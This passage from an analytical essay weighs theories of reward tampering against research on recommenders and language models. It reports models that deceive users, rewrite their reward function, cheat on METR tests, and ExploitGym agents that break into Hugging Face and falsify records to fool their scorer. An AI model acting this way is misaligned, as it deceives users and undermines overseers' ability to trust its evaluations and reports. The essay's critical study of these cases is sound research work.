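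The drift didn't stop, though. Even random recommendations caused some drift, since the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving each network to a different group of users at every step. This worked well in their simple games but not on the news site. In the rerun it slowed the drift at first and increased it later, apparently because it made the networks more accurate.

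### Provoking partisans

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation closer to Russell's hypothesis. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

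The recommender, trained with Q-learning on five types of user, learned a three-stage strategy. For a left-wing user, it used roughly the first quarter of the posts to find out the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked them. It then showed mainly left-wing posts, which the user had become more likely to click. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists didn't respond to provocation, and it simply showed them what they liked. It used the same strategy on types of user that weren't in its training.

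This looks like tampering because the recommender gives up early clicks. If it only matched posts to the user's tastes, it would gain nothing by taking a quarter of its posts from a source the user dislikes.

The gain was small, however. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has the highest click rate, and the rule earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training produced a manipulative policy when a more innocent one would have done about as well. But the rule also benefited from some polarisation, since about three of its ten random posts would have come from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans didn't train a second recommender on users with fixed preferences, which is the comparison their definition requires.

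### Short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders

Carroll and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They represented a user's tastes as a direction on a circle and started every user near the same point. Users with tastes in two other regions chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Each user's tastes also shifted towards what the user expected the recommender to offer.

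The experiment compared a recommender trained to maximise immediate engagement with one trained to maximise total engagement over the whole run. It scored the items users chose separately by the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
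|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, from users who had come to like things that they would originally, on balance, have disliked. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less, so the prediction holds only as a difference in how much the two recommenders change their users.

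The penalty reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent and kept users close to their original tastes. A designer could therefore allow long-term planning and penalise the change in tastes directly, without removing the causal path, if they can estimate how tastes would otherwise have developed. In this simulation, a model trained only on past choices estimated this well enough to rank the recommenders correctly.

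Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. In each of these simulations, the experimenters decided in advance that users could change and what would change them.

| Simulation | Built into the users | Left for training to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Interest in a topic grows whenever the site shows it | Whether selection among recommenders increases the change |
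| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Opposing posts make partisans more partisan | Whom to provoke, and when |
| Carroll and colleagues | Tastes follow what users expect to see, and some tastes make users more predictable | Whether to steer users towards those tastes |

The simulations are evidence that learning algorithms can find a way to increase their reward by changing people, if one exists, but they don't test whether real people change in these ways.

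### Language models trained on thumbs up

Chatbots can also learn from their users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on approval from simulated users. A second language model simulated most of the users.

The model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training, although it had already been through safety training. It learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted that encouragement, and to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice that a user was considering.

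Williams and colleagues then set up the therapy conversations so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Most of this isn't user tampering in the strict sense. The therapy users already wanted to do something harmful and already rewarded encouragement, so the model only had to encourage them. The risky choices are closer to tampering, because the model changed what users did in order to get better ratings later. But the experimenters had arranged for users in that scenario to enjoy the harmful choice and to rate the chatbot more highly afterwards, a set-up they call unrealistic.

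The therapy and political conversations lasted a single turn, so the model could learn bad behaviour in them without optimising for later turns, and a myopic training method such as MONA would not have prevented it. Williams and colleagues also trained over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that longer horizons make manipulation worse.

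Blocking one kind of misbehaviour sometimes produced another. In the booking task, a language model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful models.

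Williams and colleagues did not test real users, but they cite a study from about the same time by Wen and co-authors, in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. In 2025, *MONA* showed that the training horizon can change what a language model learns, but its tasks involved no user whose opinions could change.

### Experiments on real feeds

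Evidence that ranking changes people's attitudes is mixed. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes two 2023 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan and co-authors reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources, and Guess and co-authors reduced how much reshared content they saw. Neither change made attitudes less polarised. The review also describes experiments in which people's hostility to the other side fell after they interacted with mixed groups and rose after they interacted with like-minded ones. The simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study instead become more partisan when they see posts from the other side. There is evidence for that effect too, including a 2018 experiment on social media users that Kasirzadeh and Evans cite, but real users might not respond that way to a recommender that relied on it.

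More recent experiments have found effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which volunteers used social media with either the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Four of the alternatives were meant to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. Three of the ten outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance showed statistically significant effects. Polarisation fell, and there were also effects on positive experiences on the platform and time spent there.

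*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democracy up or down people's feeds. Moving them up increased hostility between parties, and moving them down reduced it. The paper also reports its own controlled experiment, in which rankings that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement polarised their audience and led people to more extreme content.

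These results make it plausible that a recommender could change its users, which the simulations had to assume. They don't show that any recommender does so because doing so serves its objective. In the field experiments, researchers chose the alternative rankings and measured how people responded. A recommender that ranks by popularity can polarise people without predicting what they will click next month, as can the short-sighted feed in the gardening example.

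None of these experiments compared a short-sighted recommender with a far-sighted one, so none tested the distinctive claim. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. A direct test would randomly assign users to two versions of the same recommender, one trained on immediate clicks and the other on clicks over several months. Both groups would then choose from the same unpersonalised set of posts, to show whether their tastes had diverged.

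Companies already have some of the means to do this. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube and Meta have led work on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, with significant gains in performance. But higher engagement wouldn't show that a far-sighted recommender had manipulated its users, because it might come from better recommendations rather than from making users' tastes easier to satisfy. A difference in tastes would be ambiguous too, since people who spend longer on a site see more posts, and their tastes may change for that reason alone. The researchers would need a third group, whose recommender also plans months ahead but isn't rewarded for clicks that result from changed tastes. If users' tastes shifted less in that group than in the ordinary far-sighted one, with similar time spent on the site, the incentive to change tastes would be the likely cause of the difference.

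## Reward tampering seen in language models

Since 2024, language models have edited files that calculated their reward, looked up hidden answers to tests, and broken into another company's servers to learn how an evaluation worked. People often cite these cases as proof that the warnings about reward tampering were right. Whether a case supports the older arguments or the causal-incentive analyses depends on what each predicted and whether an engineer who had read neither would have expected the same behavior.

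Engineers already had a simple explanation for reward tampering. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply it to language models. Developers reduce complicated goals to a single score, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well without being good. Engineers also know that a model trained to do one thing often does similar things elsewhere. Neither idea requires a theory of the agent's goals. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) dates the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem to 2016, before anyone had applied influence diagrams to it.

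### Which cases count as tampering

"Reward hacking" now covers far more than tampering. Wang and colleagues sort it into four levels. A model may exploit the surface features of good answers by writing at length or agreeing with the user. It may skip the work and make up reasoning for a correct answer. It may exploit the blind spots of the people or systems that judge it. Or it may interfere with its environment, for example by rewriting tests.

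Everitt and colleagues excluded gaming from their definition of reward tampering, so most of this falls outside it. A model that gets a high score for a long-winded answer, for example, has not changed the reward function. Only the last level clearly includes tampering.

A second mismatch concerns when the agent learns. The 2021 version of the reward tampering paper models online learning, in which an agent learns about its environment and rewards while it is deployed. Everitt and colleagues expected many of their results to carry over "in some form" to offline training, where data gathering and learning are separate phases, but left the details to later work. Developers usually train a language model, fix its weights and then test it. A model can tamper during training if it can reach the program that scores it. In a later test, the model neither learns from a higher score nor receives any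 reward for it, so any cheating reflects a tendency it acquired earlier.

### From flattery to editing the reward

In the best-known case, from 2024, Denison and co-authors at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, starting with ones that rewarded flattery. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite their own reward function, which the training had never taught them to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did so in less than 1 per cent of cases. Neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

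This is reward function tampering, but the low rate doesn't fit the older arguments well. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser would tamper whenever it was confident enough that tampering would work. These models did not tamper more than 99 per cent of the time. Perhaps they usually failed to notice the opportunity, or perhaps they weren't reward maximisers. A causal influence diagram of the experiment has a path from the model's action through the reward function to the reward, but that path is compatible with any rate of tampering.

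The more informative result is that gaming carried over from one task to another. A model might have learned a general habit of taking shortcuts, or it might have learned to pursue reward wherever it could find it. The experiment can't show which. Uuk and colleagues also caution that the experiment may not have measured the right thing, may have covered only part of the problem, and may not apply outside the laboratory, since ordinary training may never include such a sequence of tasks.

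### Skewed feedback without a motive

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a model that changed the feedback used to train it without trying to.

The researchers first trained a small language model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse answers didn't. Another language model then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't. The reverse happened in only 0.12 per cent.

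The rankings didn't separate an answer's quality from its use of the word "AI", so a reward model trained on them rewarded both. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19 per cent to 100 per cent. Yet when the judge compared pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without "AI" equally good, the bias towards the word didn't grow.

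If reward function tampering includes any inappropriate influence on the feedback that trains the reward function, this model tampered. But nothing in the experiment suggests that it did so to increase its reward, and the experimenters had built in the link between the word and the quality. An incentive analysis doesn't predict such a side effect, though anyone who has seen statistical models pick up spurious correlations would easily predict it.

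### Cheating that spreads

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic studied reward hacking in training like that used for commercial models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this study and others found that training on obvious cheating made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training.

The models cheated by exploiting poor tests or by altering the tests, which is tampering. The wider misbehaviour is neither exploitation nor tampering. An incentive to increase reward can't directly explain bad behaviour in a conversation where it earns the model nothing. Neither the older arguments nor the diagrams predict this result or rule it out. An engineer would expect cheating to spread somewhat, though perhaps not from programming to misconduct in general.

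Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, is especially hard to explain with an account based on causal paths. Developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so the model no longer disobeys anyone by taking it. The shortcut still earns the same reward by the same route, so the causal diagram keeps all its arrows. The remedy must therefore act on something other than a path from the action to the reward. Højmark and colleagues say that inoculation prompting can reduce the spread of misbehaviour, although undesirable effects can remain.

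### A model that cheated on its own measurement

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and usually reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

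| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR (2026) considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counted exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In its examples, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found concealed material that described the expected answer.

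These examples are closer to copying an answer key than to rewriting one. The scoring program worked as designed but accepted answers obtained in the wrong way, so the models were exploiting a poor test. Goodhart's law fits this well, and Dewey's warning that reinforcement-learning agents would seek reward at the expense of their designers' purpose fits it loosely. A causal diagram would show only that the model had more than one route to a high score.

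The case also complicates an expectation in the reward tampering paper, where Everitt and colleagues thought tampering would become more common as agents became more capable. Testing this requires a measure of capability that cheating doesn't distort, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest capability estimate is about 24 times the lowest.

### The agents that wanted to understand the scorer

The following month, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6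 Sol.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the right answers. But they expected the scorer to also read a record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked and make their records look legitimate.

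Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Ninety-seven showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for roughly 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

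The break-in was a search for information, so it was neither tampering nor exploiting a poor test. But the plans behind it included giving the scorer a false record, which would be input tampering, and some agents also explored ways to alter the grading process itself. Investigators examined some agents' records and found that about 7 per cent of those agents had falsified something in them, but only in small trials. The incident as a whole is best described as attempted tampering.

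#### A path that existed only in the agents' minds

The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer read their records. They could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had worked out. A correct diagram of the evaluation has no path from the record to the score, so the theorem would rule out any incentive to falsify the record, but the agents tried to falsify it anyway.

Everitt and colleagues draw the real environment, but the real ways of getting reward were irrelevant here. This diagram could reasonably be redrawn to show what the agents believed. Ring and Orseau's calculation needs no change to account for the agents' mistake, because P is the probability that the agent assigns to the delusion box, whether or not the box exists.

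The same calculation explains why impossible tasks might encourage cheating. If a failed attempt to cheat doesn't reduce its reward, an agent gains P(1 − r) by trying, where P is its confidence that cheating will work and r is the reward it expects from honest work. With P at 0.2, an agent that expects 0.9 from honest work gains only 0.02, while an agent with the same diagram that expects nothing from honest work gains 0.2.

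Other evidence points the same way, though common sense would also suggest it. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes persisting after legitimate options run out as a main precursor of reward hacking, and uses impossible tasks to study what agents do at that point. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that a model tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get into the institute's own systems during a task that was accidentally unsolvable.

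#### Failing so that others could pass

Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to give other agents information. Some arranged for information to reach the message board after their own runs had ended, too late to benefit from any favour in return.

An agent that maximises its own score has no reason to make this sacrifice. In a diagram where the utility is the agent's own score, no path leads to it from the scores of other agents. The older arguments imply the same for a reward maximiser with something to lose. Many volunteers had less to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an improperly obtained answer. That made the sacrifice smaller but doesn't explain why they made it. In their reasoning, agents often mentioned helping their peers.

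Training may have given the agents a wider goal. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody can yet say which utility node a correct diagram should have.

### Do models act on what they think earns reward?

Both the older arguments and the diagrams usually assume that the agent pursues reward, which Turner disputed for trained systems. Watching a model earn reward doesn't show whether it pursues reward. A model that tries to satisfy its users and one that tries to satisfy its grader, the program that scores it in training, behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

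Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a programming task.

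They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences. Tests of programming style showed a similar trend. As training went on, the model more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership, while its choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the model had merely become better at learning from documents.

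Two versions of o3 also reasoned in words about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from tests designed to bring out such reasoning. They took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so their written reasoning isn't a complete guide to their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

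In a further experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. These preferences concerned harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Learning a few tricks for passing tests would not explain this increase, so cheating seems to spread partly because the model also learns to attend to the grader itself.

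None of this is tampering, because the models did what they predicted the grader would reward and did not alter the grader. The results concern programming tasks and models without safety training, and they don't show what these models would do if they could edit the grader. They make a premise shared by the older arguments and the diagrams more plausible for some trained models, without favouring either approach.

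### What each theory predicted

In the table, "silent" means that a theory was compatible with both the behaviour and its absence. The predictions credited to the older arguments apply only to agents that pursue reward.

| Behaviour | Kind | Older arguments | Causal analyses | Ordinary engineering knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on gaming rewrite their reward function (2024) | Tampering | Predicted, but at a much higher rate | Silent | Predicted some carry-over, not this form |
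| A model's answers skew the feedback that trains it (2026) | Tampering in effect, without a motive | Silent | Silent | Predicted |
| Training on cheating leads to wider misbehaviour (2025) | Neither | Silent | Silent | Partly predicted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on METR's tasks (2026) | Exploiting a poor test | Predicted in general terms | Silent | Predicted |
| Agents try to deceive the ExploitGym scorer (2026) | Attempted tampering | Predicted | Silent about falsified records if the diagram shows the agents' beliefs; forbade a motive for them if it shows the real scorer | Predicted cheating, not its scale |
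| Agents risk their own scores to help others (2026) | Neither | Forbade, if they had something to lose | Forbade a motive, if utility is the agent's own score | Silent |
| o3 follows what it believes the grader rewards (2026) | Neither | Assumed | Assumed | Silent |

The causal analyses predicted nothing in any row that the other two had missed. These incidents were a poor test of those analyses, because nobody had removed a path and then checked whether the tampering stopped.

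### Differences between models and tasks

If training determines whether a model tampers, tampering rates should vary with training as well as with capability. The Decoder reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, at rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the cheating to training techniques. This is only weak evidence against the expectation that tampering grows with capability, because all five were frontier models and much of what they did, such as searching for solutions online, wasn't tampering.

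Other tests have found wider differences. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, leaves a ready-made answer where a model can find it and records whether the model uses it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) gives rates from 48.2 per cent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 per cent for Grok 4.6. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* later put Claude Opus 5.5 at 11 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in a separate set of 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan.

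These gaps may not be effects of different training objectives, because the models also differ in size, data, safety training and much else. MONA gives better evidence of the objective's effect because it changed the training horizon of a single model. Cheating rates also vary by task. According to Infobae, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of certain game tasks and 100 per cent of knowledge-work tasks such as writing reports, so a single rate for a model can hide most of the variation between tasks.

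CheatBench doesn't explicitly forbid models to use the answers it leaves accessible, and some may have treated them as allowed. One of its creators told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. Like inoculation prompting, the instruction leaves every route to a higher score open, so a diagram of those routes can't explain why it works.

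## How much credit a generic prediction earns, and what confirmation would take

The older arguments or ordinary engineering experience would have led people to expect most of the cheating by language models since 2024. A theory that makes a correct prediction seems to deserve some credit even when its rivals made the same prediction, but how much depends on what makes evidence support a theory. Philosophers disagree about that. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, find considerable disagreement about the value of successfully predicting even unexpected events. But the main accounts of evidence give similar answers when every rival made the same prediction.

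### Predictions that could have failed

Karl Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child, but he explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings and said that his "thousandfold experience" made him sure. Popper replied that he supposed the experience was now thousand-and-one-fold. He thought the new case added nothing, because Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. For example, it could explain both a man who tries to drown a child and a man who dies saving one by a need to prove that he dares to do it.

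Popper concluded that a successful prediction should count in a theory's favor only if it was risky, meaning that people who didn't know the theory would have expected something else. In his view, a good theory forbids certain events, and the more it forbids, the better it is.

An agent that doesn't tamper would not refute the claim that a standard agent "may" have a goal to tamper. Citing each new case of tampering as a success for the diagrams therefore repeats Adler's mistake. Evidence could refute a prediction based on a missing path, because the missing path rules out an incentive.

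Popper's model of a risky prediction was Einstein's claim that the sun bends starlight, which astronomers tested during an eclipse in 1919. Even this prediction was partly generic. Popper notes that classical physics could account for about half the effect under a ballistic theory of light, which treats light as a stream of projectiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives Einstein's figure as 1.75 arcseconds, so a measurement of about 0.9 would have shown that light bends but counted against his prediction. The claim that reward-seeking agents sometimes tamper is generic in the same way as the claim that light bends. A forecast of how often they tamper, or under which of two designs, would be riskier.

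In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos said that a dropped stone falling to earth is no success for Newton's theory, however often it happens. Another report of a model cheating on a test is similarly little success for a theory that predicts such cheating. Lakatos's *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970) set three conditions for a new theory to replace an old one. The new theory must predict facts that the old one made improbable or ruled out, it must explain whatever the old one explained, and some of its new predictions must turn out to be right.

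The causal-incentive analyses don't meet these conditions for replacing the older arguments. A diagram contains no quantities, so it can't reproduce Ring and Orseau's calculation about the delusion box. The analyses do make some new predictions, such as that an agent might resist an improvement to its model of the world. The clearest confirmed one concerns how agents evade an override, but researchers could also have derived it from the learning equations. By Lakatos's standard, the diagrams supplement the older arguments but make no progress where they only redescribe an old conclusion.

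### Fitting a theory to evidence afterwards

Patrick Maher's coin example shows why people trust predictions. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person names all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 are correct. Both predict heads on the 100th toss, but only the second has given us a reason to trust the prediction. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so that person probably has a reliable method.

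John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes denied that it matters in itself whether a fact was known before the theory it supports. John Worrall agrees, since astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein explained it, and it still supported his theory. Worrall thinks the important question is whether anyone needed the fact to build the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives his example of the wave theory of light. Physicists can use the light and dark bands from a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. If light is a wave, the bands support that wavelength. But they don't support the wave theory itself, because it would have fitted bands of another width just as well with a different wavelength.

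The same reasoning applies to a diagram redrawn after an incident. A diagram whose utility is the agent's own score can't explain why some agents in the attack on Hugging Face risked their scores to help others. Adding the other agents' scores to the utility makes the behaviour fit. For someone who already accepts the method, this supports the new diagram over the old one. It doesn't support the method itself, because one could have found a utility node to suit almost any behaviour.

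The new diagram could still gain support if a different prediction proved correct. For example, it implies that agents would stop volunteering if they knew nobody could read their messages, because there would no longer be a path from their sacrifice to other agents' scores.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the problem to overfitting. Measurements contain errors, and a theory that fits them too closely has probably fitted the errors as well. They imagine Penny, who forms a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie, who sees all the data before forming hers. Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit if we can't examine the two theories. If we can, we can score each on its fit, minus a penalty for every adjustable parameter, and it no longer matters how much of the data each woman saw before forming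 her theory.

Adding an arrow to a diagram after an incident is a little like adding an adjustable parameter to a statistical model. The comparison is loose, since a diagram alone assigns no probabilities, so its fit can't be scored. But the danger is similar, because a diagram with enough arrows rules out nothing.

Hitchcock and Sober also consider the case where Penny and Annie propose the same theory. The theory is then equally well supported whoever proposed it. This separates credit for proposing a theory first from evidence for the theory, which people often confuse in disputes about originality. If Omohundro and the reward tampering paper make the same claim about goal preservation, the evidence supports the claim equally in both. Omohundro deserves credit for saying it first, but that gives no further reason to believe it.

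### Tests that a false theory would probably fail

Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, argues that novelty was never the real issue. Within 24 hours of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, nineteen callers claimed responsibility. They called after the first news reports, so their claims were weak evidence. Investigators also worked from facts they already had, tracing an identification number on a piece of the wrecked van to the man who had rented it. They built their hypothesis from the evidence and were right to trust it, since the number would hardly have led to him if he hadn't rented the van.

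Mayo calls a test of a hypothesis severe to the extent that the hypothesis would probably fail it if false. A generic prediction is a poor test by this standard. If engineers would expect tampering whether or not the causal analyses are right, the analyses would pass the test even if they were wrong.

A distinctive prediction can also be tested too easily. If a designer removes a path but trains the new agent too briefly for it to do much, as may have happened in Heath's experiment, the agent will not tamper with its reward whether or not the path matters.

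Searching through results for a success causes a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study that compared many kinds of infant training with many later traits, so some correlations were likely to appear by chance. If an experimenter checks 20 independent measures of tampering, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The experimenter should therefore choose the measure before seeing the data.

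### Eighteen to one

The odds between two theories after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first theory divided by its probability under the second. The figures here are illustrative.

Suppose the claim that some language model will tamper with its reward has a probability of 0.9 under both the causal analyses and the older arguments. When a model does so, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a reader who favoured the older arguments by four to one should still favour them by four to one. Another hundred cases wouldn't change this, because each would also multiply the odds by 1.

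A generic prediction can still earn credit against people who doubted it. If a sceptic gave tampering a probability of 0.3 and both theories gave it 0.9, observing tampering favours both theories over the sceptic by three to one. Everyone who made the prediction shares that credit, and the amount depends on how many informed people expected the opposite. The amount is small here, because few engineers in 2024 would have been surprised to see a model exploit a flawed score.

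A successful prediction can greatly raise the probability of the causal analysis only if a failed one would have lowered it. Suppose the causal analysis gives a 0.9 probability that one design tampers and another doesn't, while its rival gives 0.05. If this pattern appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. A reader who started at four to one against the causal analysis now favours it by 18 to 4, which raises its probability from 20 per cent to about 82 per cent. If the pattern doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.1/0.95, or about 9.5 to 1 against the causal analysis, and its probability falls to under 3 per cent.

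The calculation can go wrong if it compares the prediction with the wrong rival theory. The realistic agent of 2016 refuses to rewrite its utility function for the same reason as an agent with current-reward-function optimisation. An experiment on current-reward-function optimisation might therefore favour both accounts over a crude theory of reward maximisation by 18 to 1 without favouring either over the other.

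Incidents also aren't independent. If five cheating models each had a likelihood ratio of 3 and counted as separate evidence, the combined ratio would be 3⁵, or 243. If all five cheat because their developers used similar training methods, the combined ratio may be little more than 3.

The last is the absence of a probability. A diagram with a path doesn't assign one to tampering, so there is nothing to put into the ratio. Treating the missing probability as 0.5 would penalise the diagram by 1.8 to 1 against a theory that gave tampering 0.9, if tampering occurred. Someone who uses diagrams can avoid the penalty by taking the 0.9 from common knowledge, but then the diagram has contributed nothing to the forecast.

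### The complaint that alignment theory can't be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They ask for a theory supported by evidence from existing systems, not from an actual superintelligence, and call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about existing systems. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain new evidence only after it appears.

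Readers who disagreed replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so arguments about it have to rely on logic. One added that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. Others have similarly argued that a theory of advanced AI shouldn't lose credit for failing to forecast present systems, just as a theory of Go shouldn't lose credit for failing to predict good chess moves.

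These replies are partly right. A valid argument stays valid whether or not anyone has run an experiment, but it can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises. One premise of most arguments about reward tampering is that training produces an agent that pursues reward. That is a factual claim about trained systems, and Turner gave reasons to doubt it.

The comparison with Go also has to apply in both directions. If a theory concerns only advanced AI, results from today's systems can't count for it any more than they can count against it. A defender who cites the attack on Hugging Face as proof that the warnings were right has accepted present systems as evidence, and should also accept the unfavorable results, such as how rarely models edited their own reward when they had the chance.

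The complaint applies less to the causal-incentive analyses than to the book. Barnett and colleagues themselves count reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, because existing systems already do it. The analyses' claims about missing paths apply to small agents that anyone can train and test now.

Even so, the people who developed the analyses haven't always presented them as a source of predictions. When a newcomer to an online forum asked whether AI alignment was falsifiable, a researcher who co-wrote the paper on path-specific objectives replied that a major goal of the group's work was to analyse different problems with consistent definitions and a shared framework. The framework's usefulness should therefore count in judging such work.

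### Credit for being useful

A theory can be useful by drawing attention to a problem before it becomes urgent. The reward tampering paper appeared in 2019, about five years before researchers reported a language model rewriting its own reward function. But the same warning was already in the older arguments. To give the diagrams some credit, we would want to find work that wouldn't have happened without them. REALab is a plausible case, because some of the people who built it had just used diagrams in writing about tampering.

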